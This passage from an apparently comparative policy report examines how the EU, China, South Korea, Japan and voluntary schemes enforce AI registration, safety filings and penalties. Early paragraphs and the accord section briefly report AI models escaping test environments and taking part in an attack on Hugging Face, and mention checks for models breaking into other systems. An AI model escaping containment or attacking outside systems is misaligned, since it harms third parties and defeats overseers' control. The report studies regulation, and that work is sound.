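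In early December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Some coverage, including Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, called these requests an investigation. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect formal proceedings against both companies to begin in December or, if the decision is delayed, in January 2027.

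The companies' best defense is probably that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Some legal experts think the act covers only models already on the market.

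The Commission can also point out that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks arising from a model's development as well as its use. OpenAI had offered GPT-5.6 in preview since June, so if the preview was available in Europe, the company already had duties for that model when the model took part in the July attack. The argument is much harder to make for the unreleased model that also took part.

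The outcome could depend on a company's filings. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If a company's model report did not consider that a model might escape from a test, or if the company left the report unchanged after an escape, the Commission could base its case on the outdated report. It would then have to prove less about the attack itself, and it would be penalizing something the company could have corrected in a few weeks.

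President Trump's hostility to EU technology rules could slow enforcement. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of a very big price. Touzet thinks the first three to six months of enforcement will set the tone for years. If she is right, dropping both cases after preparing them so publicly would do more damage than never mentioning them.

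Any fine is unlikely to come soon. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. At the same pace, a case opened in January 2027 would end around the start of 2029, and by then the companies would almost certainly have replaced the models involved.

### Daily payments for systems but not for models

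The Commission cannot impose a recurring penalty on a company for breaching its duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 101 provides only for ordinary fines, and lawmakers did not change it in July 2026. But they gave the AI Office power to impose periodic penalty payments, the EU's term for recurring penalties, in cases about certain AI systems.

The new power, in Article 75c, covers systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with exceptions for areas like policing and critical infrastructure. It also covers systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office can use the recurring fines to make a company answer an information request issued by formal decision, submit to an inspection, keep a binding commitment, carry out corrective measures or comply with a finding that it has broken the act.

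The maximum payment is 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company with €10 billion in annual turnover takes in about €27.4 million a day, so it could owe about €1.37 million a day. The total has no limit. At the maximum rate, it would exceed the 3 percent maximum for an ordinary fine after 219 days and reach 5 percent of annual turnover after a year.

The payments run from a date that the AI Office sets in its decision, so a company owes nothing under this power for the months before the decision and can avoid the payments by complying in time. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day seems to cover earlier days as well. The European payments are meant only to end a breach, and the AI Office has to use an ordinary fine to punish the earlier delay.

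Article 76 of the Digital Services Act was evidently the model for Article 75c. It has the same 5 percent ceiling, and the Commission can use it to obtain correct and complete information, carry out inspections, and enforce interim measures, commitments and findings of a breach. It also lets the Commission reduce the final sum once the company has complied, so even a very late company has a reason to comply. Article 75c has no such clause, although the Court of Justice can reduce or cancel the payments. When the Commission fined X in 2025, it set deadlines for changes to the service and warned that missing them could lead to periodic payments.

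It is hard to see a good reason for leaving models out of the daily fines, since information about dangerous capabilities is at least as urgent as information about labelling. OpenAI could owe money every day if it refused to answer a formal decision about whether ChatGPT labels its output correctly. If it refused to explain how it had tested GPT-6 for dangerous capabilities, the Commission could impose only ordinary fines, each after a separate procedure.

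The AI Office might try to get around the gap by demanding a model's safety records in a request about the chatbot. The request would have to concern duties that apply to the chatbot as a system, which for now are mainly bans on certain harmful practices and rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI. A much broader request would risk a court challenge.

National authorities have used recurring fines against an AI company under data protection law. In 2021 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gave the facial recognition company Clearview AI formal notice to stop collecting photographs of people in France and to delete those it had. Clearview did not comply, and in October 2022 the CNIL fined it €20 million and gave it two months to obey, after which it would owe €100,000 a day. In 2023 the CNIL demanded €5.2 million, equal to 52 days at the full rate.

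The CNIL had taken nearly every step that Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend, but Clearview has no office in the EU and maintained that EU law did not apply to it. When the Dutch authority fined Clearview in 2024, it said that earlier fines elsewhere did not seem to have changed the company's behavior. A daily fine puts little pressure on a company that has no assets or customers in the EU. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic earn money in Europe, so they would find such a fine much harder to ignore.

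### The database of high-risk systems

The AI Act will also have a register, but it covers systems instead of model developers. Under Article 49, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, must register itself and the system before putting the system on the market. Public authorities that use such systems must also register. Article 71 makes most of the register public, with a closed section for policing and migration. Providers must keep their entries up to date, including their contact details and whether the system is still on sale. Unlike the New York and Illinois laws, the Act does not require periodic renewal.

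Nobody has to register yet, because the July amendment postponed the rules that define these high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. Lawmakers also simplified registration for providers whose system falls in a listed area, such as hiring, but who have concluded that it isn't high-risk. These entries are worth keeping, because without them a provider could escape notice by deciding that its own system was harmless.

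Under Article 83, the national authority must order a provider that hasn't registered to correct the failure, and may set a deadline, which works as a cure period. If the provider still doesn't register, the authority must take proportionate measures to restrict or ban sales of the system, or to have it withdrawn or recalled. A developer in New York can stay unregistered indefinitely by paying $1,000 a day, whereas EU authorities can eventually take an unregistered product off the market. Because the provider first gets a chance to register, this threat is more credible than the one in Hadfield and colleagues' proposed registry.

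However, Article 83 applies when a registration "has not been carried out". A provider whose entry was three years out of date would reply that it had registered. An authority would probably have to rely on a fine under Article 99, arguing that the duty to register includes keeping the entry current. The final step in the EU's procedure therefore applies more clearly to companies that never filed than to those whose filings are out of date.

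Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents under Article 73. They will have 15 days after learning of an incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread violation. A provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete report and complete it later. Reports on systems that the AI Office supervises go to that office, which passes the relevant information to the national authority.

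Article 99 sets the penalties for systems. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1 percent for giving authorities false or incomplete answers. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones. In July 2026 lawmakers extended the lower limit to somewhat bigger firms for the two less serious categories. For a firm of that size with €100 million in turnover, the maximum for most breaches is now €3 million instead of €15 million. Member countries may also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures.

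| | General-purpose models | Systems the AI Office supervises | Other high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Commission, through the AI Office | AI Office | National authorities |
| Maximum fine for most breaches | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million |
| Maximum fine for misleading answers | 3% or €15 million | 1% or €7.5 million | 1% or €7.5 million |
| Recurring penalty | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover per day | Depends on national law |
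| Market withdrawal | On request, backed by a fine | By order | By order |

The powers in the last column depend on national authorities, which countries were slow to set up. Lawmakers cited this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Each country will need a working authority by December 2027 to check the database for missing or outdated entries.

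## China: filing, rectification orders and removal of AI services

Chinese companies have had to file certain algorithms since March 2022 and generative AI services since August 2023, whereas nobody has to use the EU's database yet. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, publishes the national list, which held 1,245 generative AI services by the end of October 2026, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

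In a Chinese filing, or *bei'an*, a company submits information about an algorithm or service, and the regulator records it and issues a number. The fines for not filing are small. Companies have more reason to fear that the regulator will suspend their service or that an app store will remove it.

### Which services have to file

The 2022 rules cover five types of algorithms that provide information to people online: those that generate content, personalize recommendations, rank items, filter search results, or dispatch work and make decisions (translated in Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*). A provider has to file only if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that it could sway what many people think or get them to act together.

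The filing includes the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of application and the type of algorithm. It also includes the provider's self-assessment of the algorithm and the text the provider proposes to make public.

In July 2023 the CAC and six other regulators issued interim measures for services such as ChatGPT, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 uses the same test of influence on public opinion, and requires services that meet it to complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing. Regulators run a separate filing process for the generative AI service itself. According to *企业AI备案了吗？*, Mondaq's guide for companies, none of these procedures replaces the others, so one chatbot may need all three.

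The service filing is the most demanding. The company explains where its model came from, what data it trained the model on, what the service can do, and how it controls content and other risks. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model has a lighter duty, called registration:

| What the company does | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Lets only its own staff use an AI tool | Neither filing nor registration |
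| Offers the public an app that directly calls a filed model | Registration with the local regulator |
| Runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers for the public | Service filing |
| Retrains a filed model so much that it controls a separate model | Service filing, most likely |

When a company registers an app, it tells the local regulator who runs the app, which model it uses, what it offers and how it handles safety. According to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), the regulator normally doesn't review the model's original training again. The app receives a launch number, which the company must display with the model's name.

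No public rule specifies how much retraining turns a registered app into a service that needs its own filing. Writing prompts or connecting a model to a company's documents usually isn't enough. Mondaq suggests checking whether the model's weights and abilities have changed and who controls the result. As in California, companies have a reason to describe a large change as a small one.

### Deadlines for changes and closures

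The 2022 rules set these deadlines for algorithm filings:

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The service starts | The company files within 10 working days |
| Filed information changes | The company updates the filing within 10 working days |
| The service ends | The company cancels the filing within 20 working days |
| The regulator receives the papers | It grants the filing and publishes it, or explains what is missing, within 30 working days |

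This update trigger is clearer than New York's because it covers any change in the filed information and sets a deadline in days. But the Chinese rules don't require companies to periodically renew or confirm an entry, so it can stay wrong for years if nobody notices the change.

Article 17 of the 2023 measures applies the same procedures for changes and cancellations to generative AI providers' algorithm filings. The rule for when to update the service filing, which gives the regulator the most information about a model, is much vaguer. According to Mondaq, a company may have to update it, or reconsider which procedure applies, after a major change in the product's functions, the source of its model or the way it offers the service. A chatbot company that adopts a new model version every month may not know which versions count as major.

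Newer rules on AI companions, which simulate a personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user, are more specific. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, list the events that require a provider to send the provincial regulator a security assessment, including launching the service, adding companion features, changing the service significantly through new technology, and reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Companies already count their users, so they could hardly claim not to know they had reached a user threshold.

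Incident reports have a much shorter deadline. Under rules from September 2025, most network operators must report a cybersecurity incident above a certain severity to the provincial regulator within four hours of learning of it, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI governance in 2025. A report written in four hours will probably lack detail, but officials can start asking questions the same day.

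### Warnings, correction orders and suspension

Under Article 31 of the 2022 rules, a company that fails to file its algorithm or update the filing first receives a warning or public criticism. The regulator also orders it to correct the failure by a set date. Chinese officials call this a rectification order, and the time allowed is a cure period.

If the company refuses, the regulator orders it to suspend "information updates" and fines it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, or roughly $1,400 to $14,000. The regulator can also do this immediately in serious cases. If a higher law covers the breach, officials apply that law's penalties instead, which can be larger.

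The fine does not grow with time, so a Chinese company that left its filing out of date for a year could still face only one fine of at most 100,000 yuan, unless the regulator opened a new case. A developer in New York would owe more than that after about two weeks at $1,000 a day.

Suspension costs a company more than a fine because the company loses business for as long as the suspension lasts. Suppose a video app earns 400,000 yuan a day from advertising, and a ban on new content halves its audience and income. The app loses 200,000 yuan a day, twice the maximum fine, and 2 million yuan after ten days. Suspension therefore works much like a recurring penalty that rises with the size of the business, without legislators having to set a daily rate. Users who move to a rival may also stay there after the suspension ends.

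The meaning of suspending "information updates" is less clear for a chatbot, which writes something new every time it answers. The 2023 measures avoid this problem by letting regulators suspend the service itself. Under Article 21, they begin with a warning, public criticism and a correction order before moving to suspension. The article leaves fines to other laws. A draft from April 2023 had proposed the same range of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but the regulators dropped it from the final text. Under Article 20, the CAC must arrange technical measures against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them.

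If a company obtained its algorithm filing by hiding facts or submitting false materials, Article 33 requires the regulator to cancel the filing and issue a warning or public criticism. In serious cases, the regulator must also suspend updates and impose a fine. A filing that was accurate when submitted but later went out of date falls under Article 31, so the company gets a chance to correct it.

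The regulator also cancels a service's filing if the service has closed without telling the regulator, or if another authority has revoked its website or business licence. These cancellations mainly keep the register accurate.

A public service that needs a filing and has none is breaking the rules, so it can be ordered to stop if its filing is cancelled, although Article 33 doesn't state that the company must close it. Getting a new filing takes time. gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that the average has fallen to two months in Beijing, which had filed 216 large models by February 2026.

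Cancelling a popular model's filing would also harm other companies whose registered apps depend on that filing. Officials might hesitate to disrupt hundreds of apps because one company submitted a false form.

Regulators sometimes move quickly to ordering a service to stop. According to a review on Mondaq, officials in Chongqing found two websites in July 2024 that offered generative AI without a security assessment or a filing. They summoned the operators for a talk and ordered them to stop the service. The review mentions no fine in either case.

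### Checks by app stores

China's deep synthesis rules, which took effect in January 2023, make app stores responsible for part of their enforcement. The rules cover tools that generate or alter text, voices, images and faces. Article 13 requires app stores to verify the security assessment and filing of apps that offer these tools. If an app breaks the rules, the store must take measures such as refusing to list it, issuing a warning, suspending it or removing it.

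Rules on labelling AI-generated content added two more checks for app stores in September 2025. Before listing an app, a store must check whether the app generates content and whether its labels are complete, according to Xie and colleagues.

Huawei's app store added a special review of generative AI filings and labels during the first phase of a national enforcement campaign in 2026. By September, the Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo stores had introduced stricter vetting and were rechecking apps already on sale, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Rechecking can catch apps whose filings the regulator cancelled after the store first accepted them.

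Apple followed in November with a new page in its app management system where developers can submit their filing information and security assessments, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). Developers must provide this information by January 31, 2027 for existing apps covered by the requirements, and when they apply for new ones. Those who use another company's technology may also have to show an agreement with that company.

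China has a few app stores do the checking that McKernon and colleagues wanted business customers to do. App stores are easier to supervise than thousands of customers.

App store checks are much better at finding missing filings than outdated ones. A store can compare an app's filing number with the public list, but it can't easily tell whether the developer has replaced the model described in the filing. The checks also don't cover websites, through which many people use AI.

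### What the lists show

The CAC published lists of newly filed services in April, July, September and November 2025, then roughly every two months in 2026. The totals below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services (January to February)*, Mondaq, Sabio and ABC Color.

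| Period | New services filed | New apps registered | Total services | Total apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations more than quadrupled between March–April and September–October, while new service filings nearly doubled. The campaign began at the end of April, and the phone makers' stores tightened their checks over the summer. This timing suggests that enforcement pushed app developers to register, but it doesn't prove it, because the market was also growing. More than 700 million people in China used generative AI by the end of June, and developers had more filed models to build on.

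The totals seem to count every filing ever granted, so they are a poor guide to how many are current. Where the regulator gives both a total and the number of new entries, the total equals the previous total plus the new entries, with nothing subtracted for services that have closed. Some of the 1,245 services have very likely shut down since the first list in April 2024.

### Penalties and campaigns in 2025 and 2026

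The CAC does much of its enforcement through campaigns lasting several months, in which local offices look for the same kinds of breach. The first phase of the 2025 campaign, from April to June, dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025). In Shanghai, officials listed unregistered AI services among six targets, alongside face cloning and apps that undress people in photographs. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that platforms there took down about 2,700 AI agents, but that figure covers all six targets.

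The next large actions concerned the labelling of AI-generated content. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) reports that in February 2026 regulators announced penalties against 13,421 accounts that had posted such content without proper labels or used it to deceive people. At the end of April they punished three online platforms for labelling failures. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists inquiries, correction orders, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible. It mentions no suspensions or fines for the platforms, so the regulators appear to have stayed near the bottom of the pyramid.

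Two days later the CAC began a four-month campaign against abuses of AI. Inspectors were to examine whether large models had the required filings, how companies reviewed safety, and whether training data was secure, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Its wider aims included stopping disinformation, protecting children and preventing distortions of classic literature.

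In July the CAC announced that the first phase had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, four times as many as in the same phase a year earlier. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* describes them all as removed. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *網信辦清朗行動第一階段處置違規AI產品1.4萬款* uses the broader word 處置 ("dealt with"), which could include products that stayed online after a correction.

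The CAC named Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek in the announcement as examples of companies that had improved their controls, not as offenders. Alibaba, for instance, had improved its keyword blocking, and DeepSeek had added checks for manipulated training data.

The CAC did not break down the 14,000 cases, so it is unclear how many involved missing or outdated filings. Missing filings were one of the first phase's main targets, along with weak content filters, poisoned training data and poor labelling. Mondaq describes one case in which an unnamed company built an app on a filed model and assumed that the model's filing covered the app. Local inspectors disagreed and told the company to complete the procedure and correct the failure.

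The total is nearly nine times the 1,586 services and apps on the two lists at the end of June. Many of the products probably didn't need their own entry, since the total includes small AI agents and websites that may have broken only content rules. Still, the gap suggests that the lists cover a fairly small part of the AI products Chinese users can find.

The campaign's second phase focused on how people use AI. By early September it had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps and over 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua. The examples involved impersonation, sexual content and harm to minors, not filings.

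China's police have also inspected services that had already filed. On December 6, 2026, the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau reported that more than 60 percent of the inspected companies had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data. Over 200 services lacked the required security grading. Some companies' practices also differed markedly from their written safety policies, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. One leading developer left the vetting and training of its data labellers entirely to a contractor.

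These findings are better evidence about the quality of filings than the campaign totals, because the inspectors checked more than the paperwork. The bureau said that a filing is an entry procedure and does not prove safety. It also warned that inspectors may use a policy against a company that can't show it carried the policy out. It complained that many app developers still rely on their supplier's filing, but did not say how many.

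The filing failures in these accounts are all missing filings or registrations. None of the accounts mentions a penalty for missing the 10-day deadline to report a change. China requires algorithm filings to be kept current, but its published record doesn't show whether anyone enforces this.

### Is a filing really a licence?

Officials justify filing on the grounds that technology changes faster than laws. Filing lets the regulator collect basic information early, watch how services develop and revise its demands without approving every algorithm in advance. Liu Tianlong, a law student in Chongqing, defends this reasoning in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025) but finds serious faults in the algorithm filing. There is also a practical argument for registering apps, because a regulator that knows only the model developers can't tell which products offer those models to the public.

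Chinese scholars disagree about what a filing legally is. Liu sorts their views into four groups:

- It is a licence, because a company can't enter the market without it.
- It is an official confirmation, which lets users and other companies rely on the provider's status.
- It is a notice, which the regulator must accept if the papers are complete.
- It is a factual act of collecting information, with no direct effect on the company's rights.

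Whether filing counts as a licence affects whether the regulator may demand it at all. China's Administrative Licensing Law bars ministries from creating licences through their own rules, and the filing rules come from the CAC and other ministries. A company whose filing was rejected could therefore argue that the regulator had imposed an unlawful licence.

Liu prefers the fourth view because officials mainly check whether the papers are complete. That view fits the algorithm filing fairly well, since a company may submit it after launching the service. It fits the generative AI filing badly, because that filing works much like a licence. The police call it an entry procedure, and Chongqing stopped two services that lacked the filing.

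Liu also criticizes the rules' scope. The 2022 rules don't define "public opinion properties", so companies turn to an older regulation on security assessments, which lists forums, chat groups, short videos, livestreams and much else. The forms are also largely the same for every company, although a shopping recommender and a video generator pose different risks.

The regulator publishes an algorithm's type, owner and filing number, and sometimes a short account of how it works. Companies largely choose what to disclose, and Liu finds that the public information is thin and hard to use. A researcher can confirm that a filing exists but usually can't check whether it is still accurate. California's published frameworks give outsiders more information, as the Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI showed.

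The filing system also serves censorship. The rules require generative AI providers to respect "core socialist values" and avoid banned content. According to Mondaq, a technical guide on AI emergencies lists serious violations of socialist values, along with large data leaks, as incidents that a company may have to report immediately. Whether a service must file depends on its influence over public opinion, whereas the American and European laws use computing power. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model for internal use in China without filing.

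The emphasis on forbidden speech may weaken safety in other areas. The police bureau found that most operators still devoted their protective resources to reducing wrong statements in model outputs, and had little verifiable control over how data and outputs were used. Companies have good reason to set these priorities when officials punish forbidden words more visibly than poor security. The same records could help officials trace a stolen identity or the source of a dissenting opinion. A foreign government could adopt the deadlines without the speech rules.

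Campaigns make enforcement hard to predict. A company may think its chance of being caught is low for most of the year and high from April to August, so it can save money by filing only when inspectors are active. Past cases also make it hard to tell whether a company would get a warning or an order to stop. But the CAC announces its targets in advance and has run AI campaigns two years in a row. Mondaq describes enforcement as becoming more routine, and permanent checks by app stores would help make it so.

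Liu mainly proposes matching a company's filing duty to the risk its algorithm poses. Regulators would consider how dangerous the algorithm is, how closely it affects the public interest, whether anyone can explain its workings, and how well the company manages itself. High-risk algorithms would go through strict review, and careful companies with simple products would have less paperwork. This would use officials' time better. But Liu also wants firm approval before launch, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a filing is not a licence.

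Liu suggests setting a fixed list of what companies may keep secret, such as trade secrets and personal data, and publishing the rest according to risk. The public could then report entries that look wrong. The regulator could make these reports more useful by showing when each company last changed or confirmed its entry and marking services that have closed.

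## South Korea, Japan and voluntary commitments: small fines or none

South Korea and Japan put much less pressure on AI companies than China does. South Korea's AI Basic Act limits fines to 30 million won, about $20,300, and the government is delaying most of them until at least January 2027. Japan's AI law has no fines. Several other schemes rely entirely on companies' promises.

### South Korea's safety duties

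The Korean act took effect on January 22, 2026, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) reported. Article 32 is the part closest to the American frontier laws. According to BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI, it applies only to AI that was trained using at least 10^26 computing operations, uses the most advanced technology, and risks broad, serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

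A company with such a model must identify, assess and reduce its risks from development through use, and set up a system for detecting and handling accidents. It sends the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the act.

In January the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That is surprising, because California uses the same computing threshold and OpenAI publishes a framework to comply with California's law. The ministry may have estimated the computing differently, or decided that no model met the other two conditions, which are much vaguer. Either way, it seems that nobody had to submit the act's main safety filing when the requirement began.

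The ministry has drafted a binding notice on how companies should carry out these duties. Under the version that BSA commented on in August 2026, a company would have to report an accident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its first response within seven days of that report, and explain the cause, the damage and its plans to prevent a repeat within 15 days. New York does not require a fuller account after the initial report.

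BSA objects that the draft defines accidents too loosely. The definition covers harm to basic rights, which under the Korean constitution include privacy, property and free expression, so a company might have to report fairly minor errors. BSA adds that companies could respond by assessing fewer risks. It wants companies to report only accidents that cause death, serious injury or major property damage.

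The Korean draft's wording needs tightening, but BSA's proposed fix resembles the threshold that kept California's reporting rule from covering OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The Korean draft might cover a similar attack on a Korean company, because the attack could violate the company's property rights or its users' privacy.

BSA's other main complaint is about modified models. The draft counts fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. If a developer trained a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and a customer added 0.6 × 10^25, the total would be 1.01 × 10^26, just over the threshold. If the change counted as substantial, the customer would have to assess the whole model, including training data it has never seen, while the original developer would have no duties under Article 32. BSA proposes limiting the customer's duties to risks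 that its own changes create. That would be fairer to the customer, but nobody would have to assess the other risks.

### The Korean representative and the order to correct

Foreign AI companies must name a representative in South Korea if they have at least 1 trillion won ($681 million) in worldwide annual revenue, 10 billion won in Korean sales or a million daily users in the country. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that OpenAI and Google met these criteria when the act took effect. The representative submits the company's safety results and gives the ministry someone who is subject to Korean law.

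According to the legal publisher Chambers, the ministry can investigate a suspected breach and, if it confirms one, order the company to correct or stop it. A company faces a fine of up to 30 million won if it ignores the order, fails to name a representative, or fails to tell users about certain kinds of AI. The law firm Cooley (2026) also lists refusing an inspection as grounds for a fine.

The Korea Herald reports that companies are fined only if they ignore an order. The lawyers' accounts are more specific and are probably right that some breaches can lead straight to a fine. But Chambers and the newspaper agree that for missing safety results the order comes first, so a company has time to correct the failure before it risks a fine.

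South Korea's maximum fine of 30 million won is tiny for the companies the act is aimed at. A company with 1 trillion won in annual revenue takes in that much about every 16 minutes. The fine does not appear to grow with time, while New York's fine of $1,000 a day would exceed the Korean maximum on the 21st day. An order to stop a service would hurt a company far more, but the maximum fine for defying the order is the same. A large company would therefore obey mainly to protect its reputation and its relationship with the ministry.

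### What the Korean ministry has done so far

The ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year. It makes exceptions for serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency that helps exporters. The deferral could end on January 22, 2027, but officials have said they may extend it.

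So far the ministry has mostly advised companies. It runs a help desk through a software industry association and has published guidelines on the act's main duties, including safety for advanced AI. In March 2026 it set up a study group of academics, companies and civil society groups to recommend changes to the act. BSA, which belongs to the group, asked the ministry to postpone the safety notice until the group had finished. The notice was still a draft in late August.

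The ministry is also rewriting its guidelines on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that can seriously affect people's safety or rights, and hopes to finish by January 2027. Companies can ask the ministry to confirm whether their products count as high-impact, but it had received only about ten requests by September, according to Seoul Shinmun, a Korean newspaper. Companies have little reason to ask while the ministry is holding off on fines, especially if their products might qualify.

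A critic writing for the IAPP, an association for privacy specialists, argued that the ministry had removed the act's consequences. The critic quoted official documents that describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The critic also called the delay "multi-year", which will be accurate only if the ministry extends it.

The delay makes sense for Article 32, since the ministry is still working out what companies should submit and at first thought that no model qualified. It is harder to justify for the requirement to name a representative, because OpenAI and Google met the criteria on the first day and naming one takes little work.

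### Japan's power to advise and publish

Japan's AI Promotion Act dates from June 2025. Its stated purpose is to promote AI as a foundation of the country's economy and society (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025). Article 7 obliges companies that use AI in their business to cooperate with government measures. The act doesn't require companies to register, publish a safety framework or report incidents, so it creates no filings that could go out of date.

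Under Article 16, the government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance and advice. It may also publish information about the companies, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. Publicity is therefore the act's harshest measure, although other Japanese laws still apply to AI companies.

In January 2026 Japan's government began looking into Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, over sexualized images. Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, asked X for immediate improvements but had received no answer by January 16, according to The Vibes' *Japan launches probe into X’s AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns* (2026), which drew on a Reuters report. It is unclear whether Onoda relied on Article 16, which a minister does not need for such a request.

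The government has also published studies of AI's effects on society, as Bird & Bird's *Japan's AI Governance* describes, but it doesn't appear to have published formal findings against a named company under the act. Japanese companies have traditionally followed official advice even when it isn't binding. A foreign company that depends less on officials' goodwill may not do so, and the Grok case alone can't show how often the approach works.

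### Promises made in Seoul, to the G7 and at the White House

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which eventually had 20 signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them.

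Eight of the 20 signatories had still published no framework by November 2025, well after the deadline, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They included all three Chinese signatories: MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. The summit's organizers had set no date for later updates and no procedure for removing a company that broke its promise, so the eight could go on calling themselves signatories.

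The Hiroshima AI Process, a project of the G7 rich democracies, produced a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The code contains 11 commitments, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies did not sign it as they had signed national pledges. Since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, has collected and published companies' answers to a common questionnaire about how they follow the code. Twenty organizations took part in the first round.

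The OECD invites participants to update their answers every year, and its framework is the only one of these schemes with a regular date for updates. Taking part is voluntary, so a company that stops after the first year breaks no rule.

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

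- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

None of the four requires a company to publish anything. The accord has no penalties, and it leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". He said about ten people would watch over the enterprise and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But the accord gives an overseer no power to demand documents or remove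 a signatory.

| Scheme | What companies promised to publish | When they update it | Removal of a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Reports on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | With each significant new model | No procedure |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A safety framework | No date | No procedure |
| OECD reporting framework, 2025 | Answers to a questionnaire | Yearly, by invitation | Nobody signs up, so there is no signatory to remove |
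| White House accord, 2026 | Nothing | No date | No procedure |

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in a post that the accord should give people more confidence in the technology (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The audits may well help boards, but the public would have to trust what a board says about the results. Illinois, by contrast, will make large developers publish redacted audit reports.

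The accord could mean real changes for a few companies, although *Incumbent Advantage*, from the opinion newsletter AI Central, argues that it only describes what every signatory already does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks of 12 companies and scored seven of them zero on involving internal auditors. Some of the seven may have had auditors without mentioning them, or may have hired them since.

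### How companies scored against their promises

Wang and colleagues examined the eight commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House, most of them in 2023. They turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on what each had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 75.6 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points, and Apple lowest, with four, although Apple had signed only in July 2024.

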